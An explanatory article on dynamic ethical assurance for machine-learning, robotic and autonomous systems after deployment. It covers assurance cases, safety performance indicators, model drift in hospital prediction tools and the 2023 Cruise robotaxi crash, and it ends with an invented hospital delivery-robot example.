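# Dynamic ethical assurance: overseeing machine-learning, robotic and autonomous systems after deployment

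## What dynamic ethical assurance means

Dynamic ethical assurance means continuing to show that a machine-learning, robotic or autonomous system is safe and ethically acceptable after deployment, and enabling people to step in when something unexpected happens. It grew out of safety engineering, where specialists have long written structured arguments that an aircraft or a nuclear plant is safe enough to operate. Traditionally, they did most of this work before the system entered service. Dynamic assurance continues it for as long as the system runs, and ethical assurance extends it beyond safety to include concerns such as fairness, privacy and people's freedom to choose.

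### A case from San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2021) gave it a permit to operate on surface streets in designated parts of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and in weather no worse than light rain and light fog. Engineers call the conditions that a system is designed for and approved to operate in its operational design domain. Cruise had to identify that domain and certify that it had tested the cars and was satisfied that they were safe. In August 2023 a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2023), allowed Cruise to charge fares for driverless rides at any hour. In the same announcement, Commissioner John Reynolds said that the data to judge such cars against human drivers did not yet exist.

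The crash came less than eight weeks later, on the evening of 2 October. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs it from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. A pedestrian crossed against the signal and stopped in the lane next to a Cruise car's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver hit her there, and the impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had no passengers. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved again, because its software had classed the collision as a side impact and ordered it to pull over out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the car would not have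 dragged her if it had waited for them to confirm that it could move.

The investigators found no hardware or software failure, and the car never exceeded 19.1 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit. Pulling over was a safety feature, but the design lacked a reliable way to recognise that a person might be under the car. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that driverless cars are bound to meet accidents that other people start, and that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the same fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a large fleet could not count on going years without such a collision,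 as a small one could.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The international standards bodies define assurance, in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Put more fully, assurance is justified confidence, open to review, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. An assurance case sets out the grounds as a structured argument, with evidence behind it, and a safety case is an assurance case about safety. It has four ingredients:

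- a claim, which is a true-or-false statement about some property of the system, for a stated period and under stated conditions
- evidence, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits
- an argument, which explains why that evidence supports the claim
- the context in which the claim applies, including the operational design domain.

Under the standard, a claim has a duration and the argument has to be sound, which means that every premise in it is true. Both details matter a good deal once a system is in use. A premise can become false over time, and the case then fails the standard's own definition even if nobody has changed the document. However, the standard's scope excludes the assurance of services that an operator runs on an ongoing basis, such as a robotaxi fleet.

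Engineers commonly draw an assurance case as a diagram, usually in Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), each kind of element has its own shape, an arrow with a solid head means "supported by", and an arrow with a hollow head means "in the context of". The example below is invented and far smaller than a real case.

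| Element | Shape | Text in the box | Arrow leading to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 (the main claim) | Rectangle | The car does not worsen the injuries of a person it has struck. | None |
| Context 1 | Rounded rectangle | Driverless service in San Francisco, within the permit's limits | Hollow head, from Goal 1 |
| Goal 2 (a supporting claim) | Rectangle | The car stays still after any collision that may have left a person under or against it. | Solid head, from Goal 1 |
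| Solution 1 (the evidence) | Circle | Results of simulated collisions | Solid head, from Goal 2 |

Larger diagrams add a parallelogram, called a strategy, to explain how several supporting goals together establish the goal above them. They also mark assumptions, which are deliberately left unsupported. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

A reviewer who reads the example from the bottom would ask which collisions the company simulated. If none involved a person low on the ground in the car's path, Solution 1 does not establish Goal 2, and the reviewer can point out the gap before anyone is hurt. The diagram helps people find such gaps, but the Working Group says explicitly that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true, and it leaves readers to decide whether the evidence is enough.

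The notation can also express claims about other values. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, proposed using the same kind of argument for goals such as fairness, accountability and explainability. Ethical assurance in this sense means assurance that using a system is ethically acceptable, and safety is one part of it. A taxi company might claim, for example, that people in poorer districts wait no longer for a car than anyone else, and offer its trip records as evidence. Someone must first decide whether equal waiting is the right meaning of "fair". Burr and Leslie therefore want affected people to take part in the deliberation, and regard their participation as necessary for the case to be morally legitimate. This use of the method is less established than safety cases, which regulated industries have relied on for decades, because Burr and Leslie offered a proposal with an illustrative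 example.

### Which systems, and at what stage

The three kinds of system overlap. A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A robotic system senses and acts on the physical world through a machine. An autonomous system chooses its actions for some time without a person directing each one. A robotaxi is all three. Software that scores loan applications may be only a machine-learning system, if a bank employee makes the decision.

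*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot is autonomous, but its safety controller works from two fixed thresholds. Above the first, the robot slows down, and above the second, it halts and waits for retrieval. In both modes it ignores its operator's commands, to prevent an unsafe override.

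These differences affect what can go wrong. Cruise's car sped up while the pedestrian was crossing its lane because a machine-learning component predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. The nuclear robot's controller makes no such prediction, but an engineer may have set its thresholds badly. A person who spots the mistake during a patrol cannot simply take over.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also distinguish static assurance, the evidence and argument that developers produce before deployment, from dynamic assurance, which concerns whether the system continues to meet its safety requirements while it runs, as conditions inside and around it change. They call the work of restoring confidence after an update evolution-time assurance. Operators face both problems together, so it is simpler to define dynamic assurance broadly, as assurance that people check and revise against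 evidence from operation for as long as the system is in use, including after updates.

The idea is some years old. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits Denney and colleagues with the first account of dynamic safety cases. Interest has grown because traditional assurance cases suit newer systems poorly. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), these cases assume that the system and the body of evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the process of change. Autonomous systems built on AI put all three assumptions in doubt. It is debatable whether autonomy makes this a new problem or a harder version of an old one.

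Surroundings can change within hours. In Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025, workers put up a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8:00 a.m. At 9:49 an Amazon delivery drone hit it. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, a second drone struck while the crane's operator was still assessing the first strike. Nobody was hurt. An accurate survey of the route the day before would have shown no crane. The second strike also illustrates that evidence from operation is of little use unless it reaches someone who can act on it in time.

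Abeywickrama and colleagues describe how a dynamic case could work in practice. Each claim that depends on conditions in the field has a monitor. Some monitors check an assumption, such as one about sensor data, and others compare a confidence score with a threshold such as 0.95. When a monitor detects a violation, or the score falls too low, the claim goes back to "reopened" in the diagram. Engineers then sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, decide whether each doubtful claim needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review, and close it again once they have the new evidence. The team has so far implemented only the pre-deployment stage, for safety-related requirements in the nuclear robot scenario, and the remaining stages exist only as a design.

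Dynamic assurance is also hard to scale. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles including too much incoming evidence, the computational complexity of updating arguments automatically, and a lack of common standards. Until these obstacles ease, an operator has to choose a limited number of claims to watch closely.

### The system and the organisation that runs it

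An assurance case can be about an organisation as well as a machine, and the Cruise crash is a good reason to write both. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), issued 22 days after the crash, gave separate grounds for withdrawing the company's driverless permits, including that the vehicles were not safe for the public's operation and that the manufacturer had misrepresented information about their safety.

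According to Koopman's timeline, the remote staff could see and hear what had happened almost at once, yet Cruise first logged the event as a minor collision. Its crisis team did not establish that the car had dragged the pedestrian until 3:45 the next morning, when it used the remote centre's data. There is no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did. Staff did not follow the company's response playbook because it was "too manually intensive". By the time Cruise was talking to regulators and the press, more than 100 people in the company knew about the dragging, but Cruise did not volunteer the information. Koopman had to rely on reports that the company paid for, one of them heavily redacted, and advises readers to assume that they show Cruise in the best available light.

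Cruise issued a software update for 950 units and stated that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. This addressed a claim about the car, but it could not fix the hand-over between remote staff and the crisis team, or the decision to keep quiet. *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty* (Chapman, 2024) reports that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reporting and required a plan for better compliance. Cruise had installed the update on its supervised test fleet, but NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) states that the company had ceased business operations by January 2025. There was therefore little chance to learn how the update would perform without a driver on board.

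An operator therefore needs organisational claims too, for example that remote staff alert the emergency services whenever they suspect an injury. Call logs and regular drills could provide evidence. If such a claim is false, there may be no intervention even if the vehicle has a good monitor.

### The York workshop and the working loop

Nineteen discussants took up these questions at a University of York workshop on 22 January 2021, and Zoë Porter wrote the report. They widely agreed that machine-learning, robotic and autonomous systems need dynamic assurance, so that people can target interventions over time. The discussants included the political philosopher Annette Zimmermann, the safety engineer John McDermid, the computer scientist Sarvapali Ramchurn and the ethicist David Leslie. In an October 2021 paper, Burr and Leslie object to governance methods, including audits, that are applied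 from outside a technology's development and arrive "a moment too late". They want reflection on values at every stage of a project. On that view, monitoring after deployment cannot make up for a poor case at the start, since monitors would have no clear claim to test.

The workshop was an expert discussion, and participants did not compare systems with and without dynamic assurance. Their agreement is a reason to develop the approach, but it is weak evidence that the approach prevents harm.

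The approach is a loop. An operator states a claim, for instance that its cars do not worsen the injuries of a person they have struck. It then chooses an indicator, which is a quantity to measure, with a threshold and an exposure over which to count it. The indicator might be the number of times per million miles that a car moves off after a collision before a person has confirmed that the way is clear. A count above the threshold is a signal, and so is a single event as grave as the one in San Francisco. People then judge whether the signal was caused by a faulty sensor, a known weakness or a hazard that nobody had listed. They intervene by correcting, restricting, pausing, changing or withdrawing the system, preferably under a revision rule agreed beforehand, and check that the change removed the cause without creating another problem. Finally, they revise the claim and its evidence. The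 new claim might be only that the car will stay still until a remote operator has confirmed that nobody is underneath. They then start counting again.

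## Why approval before deployment does not last

Approval is based on evidence about one version of a system in the conditions its developers tested. After approval, the system, its operating conditions and the way people use it can all change, which leaves the evidence out of date. Even before anything changes, a flawless test record is weaker evidence against rare accidents than most people would expect.

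### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose that a system completes n test runs without a failure, that the runs are independent, and that each has the same unknown probability of failure, p. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, statisticians ask which failure rate would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A hundred runs without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

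*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) discusses an aircraft that uses a neural network to steer itself along a runway's centreline. It sets an illustrative target of no more than one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations. Setting 3/n equal to one in a million gives n = 3 million, so the operator would need three million operations without a departure. One million would not be enough, because a system with three times the target rate would still complete a million operations without a departure about 5% of the time. If one departure did occur, the operator would need a total of about 4.7 million operations to support the same claim.

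If the fault behind the San Francisco crash was as rare as Cruise estimated, a company would need to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles without a failure to rule out an equally rare fault with 95% confidence. Few developers can test on this scale before approval.

The bound also depends on p staying the same in every run. A new version of the software has its own failure rate, and the old version's clean runs are not a sample of it, so strictly n goes back to zero. After 100,000 clean operations with the new version, the bound is 3 in 100,000, which is thirty times the target. Engineers may argue that an update could not have affected the steering and that the old count still applies. They may well be right, but the old test results cannot establish that.

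A change in conditions has a similar effect. Suppose that, after approval, 1% of taxi operations take place in weather that the tests never included, and that the aircraft leaves the runway once in every 1,000 of those operations. That adds 0.01 × 0.001, or ten failures per million operations, to the overall rate. The record of three million clean operations is still accurate, but the failure rate is now at least ten times the target.

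### Changes outside the system

A boundary drawn around the machine, its software and the people who run it is useful. Those people may hear about changes outside the boundary only after they happen. The boundary's position is partly a matter of choice. A hospital's laboratory is outside a prediction model but inside the hospital, so an assurance case about the hospital would have to cover the laboratory.

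The distribution of inputs, p(x), can change while the probability of each answer given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this covariate shift in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

It can be hard to guess which changes in a model's inputs will matter. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated the deployment of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When one hospital changed how many of certain blood tests it carried out, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above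 one who survived (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two other hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version. This produced no detectable shift, even though it sounds like the bigger change.

In other cases the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. Hodge and colleagues call this concept shift, meaning that p(y|x) changes while p(x) does not. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the hypothetical example of a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths from patients treated before vaccination. After mass vaccination, it would greatly overestimate the risk. A model can also change the relation by influencing care. If its warning leads doctors to save a patient, a sound prediction looks like a false alarm in the records. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*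 describes a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, in which the model's influence on care made its later predictions less accurate.

The environment can change too, sometimes without any obvious sign in the sensor data. When a car's tyres have less grip, the same steering command moves it differently, although the camera image may look much the same. Other changes are abrupt, such as the crane that went up on a delivery drone's route in Arizona. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, hospitals' patients and their symptoms changed so much that one sepsis model issued 43% more alerts and was temporarily taken out of use (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging algorithmic bias*).

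Lastly, the people a system affects may change, or may come to expect something different from it. Davis and colleagues used 2013 records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to build models that predict surgical complications, then tested them on later patients up to 2023. Women's share of operations rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023, but the initial performance estimates were least certain for women because there were so few of them at the start.

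Changes in what people expect are harder to track. A taxi company might promise equal waiting times in rich and poor districts, and keep that promise. If residents later decide that fairness also requires equal fares or cars that take wheelchairs, accurate records of waiting times will no longer be enough to show that the service is fair, and the company will only find this out by asking people.

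### Changes inside the system

Faults inside the system can corrupt its inputs, for example when a camera mounting wears loose or one software module uses Celsius and another uses Fahrenheit. Deliberate changes, including those engineers make to improve the system, deserve as much attention as faults.

Davis and colleagues updated their models whenever the risk estimates became less reliable across the whole patient population. They recalibrated the model for unplanned readmission to hospital six times in ten years. This restored its overall accuracy to the original level or better, but reduced its sensitivity (the share of actual readmissions it flagged) to below the level in the 2013 tests. Without updates, the original model had become more sensitive over time. An operator who updated the model but kept using the old test report would therefore have overstated its sensitivity. Systems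 that keep learning in use present the same problem, but have no clear release date to prompt a new test.

Putting a system to a new use can weaken the evidence behind its approval, even if the software stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a hospital cleaning robot that staff reassign to delivering medical supplies. It works in the same building but meets a different mix of situations. A robot that switches from dealing with staff to dealing with patients has a new task and affects different people.

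The least visible change is in how people operate the system. Safety engineers call it practical drift when people relax safeguards in everyday operation and safety margins gradually shrink. Denney and Pai illustrate it with their taxiing aircraft, which has several barriers against leaving the runway, including software that monitors the controller, a back-up controller, a way to disengage the camera-based steering, and emergency braking. On a large, dry runway in clear weather, an airport may want each aircraft off the runway sooner. Operators could then let the aircraft stray further from the centreline, or wait longer before disengaging the automatic steering. Either choice violates a claim in the original safety case, but more aircraft get through and nothing bad happens. The operators come to see the new practice as normal, and may then loosen another barrier.

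Denney and Pai stress that this is a trade-off, not an attempt to subvert safety. They compare it to driving with the flow of traffic when everyone is over the speed limit. An accident-free record makes the problem worse, because operators take it as evidence that the safeguard was unnecessary. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 uneventful operations since the change would be consistent with an accident rate of up to 3 in 1,000. The example is hypothetical, but Cruise's staff did something comparable when they set aside the company's response playbook.

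### How far models have deteriorated in practice

These mechanisms show that systems can deteriorate. The best recent evidence of how much they do comes from medicine, where hospitals record what happens to patients. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months in one large healthcare organisation. Staff used all four in routine care, and nobody changed the models, their input definitions or their alert thresholds during that time. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

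Kopanitsa measured AUROC, which shows how well a model ranks patients by risk, and calibration, which shows whether the predicted risks are accurate. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means that the model's predictions overstate the differences in risk between patients.

| What the system predicts | AUROC before deployment | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope before deployment | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
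|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the sepsis model's AUROC fell by just 0.01, and a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have seen little cause for concern. Meanwhile, the model's calibration slope dropped from 0.99 to 0.86. Clinical alerts depend on fixed risk thresholds, so if the predicted risks are wrong, the wrong number of patients cross the threshold, even when the model still ranks them in roughly the right order.

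Worsening calibration was most closely associated with changes in how data reached the models, such as missing vital signs or late laboratory results. The patients had not changed much. For the intensive-care model, the association with missing inputs was about eight times as strong as that with patient demographics (−0.42 against −0.05 in standardised units). Kopanitsa does not claim that missing data caused the decline.

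The study has other limitations. It covers one organisation and left out any system that engineers had retrained, so it shows what happens to models that nobody maintains. It did not measure harm to patients. Some of the apparent miscalibration could also have arisen because staff acted on alerts and prevented the outcomes that the models had predicted.

Retraining may not fully solve the problem either. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports on fraud detection models over four successive periods. Their F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught, fell by between 24% and 30%. The score of the model that was never retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions did 6.4% to 9.5% better, but each also declined in later periods. Fraud meanwhile became somewhat rarer, which tends to lower F1 scores even when a detector is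 no worse, so the models may have deteriorated less than these figures suggest.

Some models last well. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on Hong Kong patients admitted in 2018. A model built from 2008 data alone had an AUROC of 0.85, only slightly below the 0.88 of the best model, which was built from 2013 data. But AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and in Kopanitsa's study ranking declined more slowly than calibration. A hospital that relied on the exact risk percentages would still need to check calibration.

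In an often-quoted 2022 result, Vela and colleagues found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading this as the share of medical tools that will fail, and calls deterioration a potential risk that is neither universal nor inevitable. That seems the right way to read the newer studies too. Operators have good reason to check a model, but they cannot infer from its age alone that it has deteriorated.

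Much less is known about whether ethical properties last. The most direct evidence comes from Davis and colleagues, who studied 1.74 million operations in all, although their models were built for research and no hospital was using them. In 2013 their pneumonia model was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Over the next ten years its accuracy fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, and a gap opened up. Updating the model made it more accurate for both groups but did not close the gap.

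The results also depended on the measure of fairness. In the same pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between women and men widened, while the calibration gap narrowed because calibration got worse for men. An operator who had promised "fairness" without choosing a measure could have reported either result.

The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice since 2019. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) note in *State of the AI* that few published reports describe practical experience of monitoring such tools.

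### Whether autonomy is a special case

Drugs, dams and chemical plants also face conditions that nobody tested. At the York workshop, the discussants disagreed about how exceptional autonomous systems are. Zimmermann and the computer scientist Michael Fisher argued that medicine, environmental regulation and control engineering already manage this kind of uncertainty. Drug regulation illustrates their point. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (the 3/n rule), so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

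Fisher also agreed with Leslie and the safety engineer Simon Burton that it is new for machines to take over decisions that people used to make. The two positions are compatible, because a field with long experience of uncertainty can still have little experience of handing the judgement that deals with it to machines.

Fisher developed the second point eight months later in a talk, *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2021). He argued that current approaches to certification often assume a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will not change over the system's life. Engineers can list every decision a machine might need to make and program the answers only when its environment is known and predictable. In an uncertain environment, they have to verify how and why the machine decides as well as what it does. He also said that all probabilistic models of real environments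 are wrong, and that "we don't know how wrong". For systems that learn through complex feedback, a small error in such a model can have very large effects, so the model provides weak evidence.

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that engineers can keep existing safety processes for autonomous systems but must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

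The hospital studies bear on this dispute because the systems that Kopanitsa followed were not autonomous. They gave scores and alerts to clinicians, who decided what to do, and the systems' performance still declined. So evidence can go out of date even when no decisions are handed to a machine, as one would expect from Zimmermann and Fisher's comparison with other fields. Autonomy affects whether a person can catch the resulting errors. A doctor who gets an odd sepsis score can look at the patient and ignore the score, but a driverless car may have nobody in a position to do the same, so the company has to provide for that in the car's design and in its remote operations.

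Fisher does not think that monitoring alone is enough. In the same talk he criticised the popular practice of building an autonomous system, letting it act freely, and relying on a monitor to flag bad behaviour. He would separate the decision-making component from the learning components and write it in explicit logic, so that engineers can prove properties of it before deployment. They would test or monitor the learning components, and try out the whole system in practice. The proof would still depend on the information about the world that the learning components supply, and changes after approval can make that information unreliable.

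## From the assurance case to the indicators worth watching

No operator can watch for everything that could undermine an approval. Operators often monitor whatever data their system already collects, or whatever their engineers think is important. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose starting from the safety case instead. The safety case records why people believed the system was safe enough to use, so engineers can go through those reasons and ask what would make each one false.

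### Dynamic safety cases

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli laid the groundwork in 2015 with *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, which uses an example from aviation. They wanted engineers to manage safety proactively, before accidents happened. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a later set of slides on the same work, lists four attributes of a dynamic safety case:

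- continuity: safety is a matter of how people operate the system, as well as how they designed it
- proactivity: engineers look for the precursors of hazardous behaviour, and not only for faults and failures
- computability: they calculate their current confidence from operating data, which may need a high degree of automation
- updatability: the argument is well formed but unfinished, with open tasks that people continue to work on.

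The work has four stages, which Habli calls identify, monitor, analyse and respond. Suppose an aviation safety case assumes that traffic stays below a certain density. Engineers identify this assumption as a source of uncertainty and link it to a variable they can observe. They monitor the traffic, analyse whether it has reached the limit, and respond according to update rules they wrote beforehand. One of Habli's sample rules removes the parts of the argument that depend on the traffic assumption once that assumption is false. Another creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold. Removing part of the argument corrects the document but does not reduce the traffic, so someone also has to change the operation.

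Habli's slides also show pages from a Boeing 757 handbook beside the same pages with pilots' notes on them. A safety case can similarly differ from everyday practice, and an indicator is most useful if it measures the practice.

### Questioning each claim

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate their method with the part of a driverless car that detects objects. The safety case claims that this component meets a particular safety requirement. It supports the claim with test results, and with further claims that the tests covered the expected conditions, that the test platform resembled the real car, and that a design review found no hazardous errors. Engineers then take four steps:

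1. They go through the argument element by element and ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat each one. The answer is a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim or the evidence for it.
2. They state what evidence would show that the defeater is true.
3. They specify what to monitor, how to judge it, and what result will trigger a review.
4. If the trigger is reached, they assess which parts of the argument it affects, and either rebut the challenge or act on it.

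Some of the results look like this:

| Defeater | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The component performs worse on the road than in tests. | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles, across the fleet | A rate more than 10% above the test result |
| Operating conditions differ from those predicted. | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the tests |
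| Someone has changed the car since deployment. | Reports of physical changes, such as new sensors | Notice of a modification |
| The car is running different software. | The software version | An unapproved version |

Several of these monitors are records that people keep rather than sensors on the car, so an operator that looked only at the data its cars transmit could miss a change made in a repair workshop.

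The 10% trigger is deliberately early. In the example, the component had comfortably exceeded its requirement in testing, so a small decline would not make the car unsafe, but it would show that the test results no longer described the car's performance. Engineers would then investigate whether the roads differed from those in the tests, the problem affected only one region, or they had set the trigger badly. They might find that other sensors were still detecting the pedestrians, and record that as a rebuttal. Otherwise they would limit the car's speed or area of use, or ground the fleet in an extreme case, and state the restriction at the top of the safety case.

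Obtaining the data may be the hardest part. A car cannot log a pedestrian it never detected, so counting misses requires a second source, such as another sensor or a person reviewing video. Simulation avoids this problem. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* uses an indicator that records a violation whenever a detector misses at least half of the traffic cones within a set distance, and the simulator supplies the cones' true positions.

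Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method gives engineers a reason for each monitor, but its results depend on how well the engineers imagine what could go wrong. In 2023 the method's effectiveness in operation was still left to future work, and the worked example covers only safety. Engineers could question a fairness claim in the same way, though measuring fairness has its own problems.

### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

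UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The third edition added driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard requires developers to attach safety performance indicators to their safety case.

The term was originally so broad that people applied it to measurements with little bearing on safety. Koopman and the engineer Aaron Kane narrowed it in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), which defines an indicator as a metric (a measured value) combined with a threshold for judging whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. The standard now uses their definition. If a camera misses 1% of objects, for example, that figure is only a metric. It becomes an indicator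 when engineers decide how many misses the car can tolerate, given its other sensors, and name the claim that would be false above that number.

Koopman and Kane treat a violation as proof that the claim is false, whereas Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow engineers to rebut it. The two views are compatible if the team is clear about which claim the threshold applies to. A miss rate 11% above the test result falsifies the claim that the car performs as it did in testing, but not the claim that it meets its safety requirement, which may allow a much higher rate.

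Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators count events that may come before harm, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also highly recommends comparing the risk that leading indicators predict with the harm that later occurs. Without this check, a company could spend years reducing fail-safe activations that were unrelated to its collisions.

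Business indicators measure something other than safety. Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have nothing to do with crashes. The Joint Research Centre's *Safety Performance Indicators*, European guidance on industrial safety, warns that irrelevant indicators cost money and distract from real hazards. It adds that smaller companies may need very few indicators, if any.

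### From measure to metric to indicator

Denney and Pai describe how to build an indicator from raw data, using the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A measure is something people or instruments observe directly, such as whether the camera-based steering disengaged when it should have. A metric is a value calculated from measures, such as the number of failed disengagements. An indicator adds a threshold and an exposure to a metric.

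In one example, the steering failed to disengage in 8 of 32 flight tests, a success rate of 75%. Denney and Pai add one standard deviation to get a cautious target of about 82.5%. They turn this into an indicator of no more than two failures in ten taxi operations at dusk, in low visibility and on a wet runway.

Such a short exposure makes the indicator unreliable. If the true success rate had stayed at 75% since the tests, and each operation needed one disengagement, ten operations would produce more than two failures, and so a false alarm, about 47% of the time. If the success rate had fallen to 60%, the indicator would still miss the decline about 17% of the time. A longer exposure would reduce both errors, but the operator would have to wait longer for an answer.

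The definition of the metric must also stay fixed when practice changes. Suppose an airport starts letting aircraft drift further before the steering disengages. Denney and Pai would still count each late disengagement as a failure under the original requirement. If the airport changed the definition to match the new practice, the count would fall while the safety margin shrank.

Finally, Denney and Pai require the indicators and the argument to be consistent. They define one operation, F, that extracts the indicators from an argument, and another, G, that builds a skeleton argument around a set of indicators. Applying G and then F to a set of indicators must return exactly the same indicators. Applying F and then G to an argument must produce a simpler version of it, with no reasoning that the original lacks. In practice, every indicator needs a place in the argument, and every quantifiable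 part of the argument needs an indicator. They only outline the mathematics, and they leave out changes such as replacing a safety barrier.

### A worked example: a hospital delivery robot

In an invented example, a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines along its ward corridors. The assurance case for the robot includes the claim that it gives way to patients in at least 99% of encounters, meaning times when the two would otherwise pass within a metre of each other. The evidence is a set of trials with volunteers, some in wheelchairs.

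A nurse reading the case points out that nobody in the trials was pushing a drip stand. A porter adds that staff can press a "proceed" button when the robot stops, and may use it to hurry the robot along. The nurse's defeater concerns what the robot can detect, while the porter's concerns practical drift among the people who use it.

| | The robot fails to notice some patients | Staff hurry the robot past people |
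|---|---|---|
| Measures | Encounters, and whether the robot gave way | Button presses, distance to the nearest person, deliveries |
| Metric | Number of failures to give way | Number of presses with someone within two metres |
| Threshold | More than 6 | More than 5 |
| Exposure | 300 observed encounters each month | The latest 1,000 deliveries |
| Data source | Observers on the wards at randomly chosen hours | The robot's command log and distance sensor |
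| Owner | The patient safety lead | The senior nurse |
| First response | Review the failures within a day and keep the robot off the affected wards | Talk to staff within a week and disable the button if the presses continue |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying how to respond to an alarm, by when, and who has the authority to resolve the problem, because an alarm is useless if it comes too late for anyone to intervene safely. Neither indicator is suitable for emergencies. Staff should stop the robot at once if it touches a patient, whatever the monthly count.

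The hospital uses human observers for the first indicator because the robot's log would leave out patients the robot failed to notice. The threshold of six is a compromise between missing real problems and raising false alarms. A robot that fails in exactly 1% of encounters, the limit in the claim, will exceed the threshold in about 3% of months, and one that fails in 3% of encounters will exceed it in about 80% of months. With a threshold of zero, a robot that failed in only 0.5% of encounters, and so performed better than claimed, would set off an alarm in 78% of months, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

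The senior nurse is responsible for the second indicator because the logistics manager has an interest in fast deliveries. Deliveries per hour, a business indicator, would improve if staff pressed the button more often, so a hospital that watched only that number would mistake the loss of a safeguard for progress.

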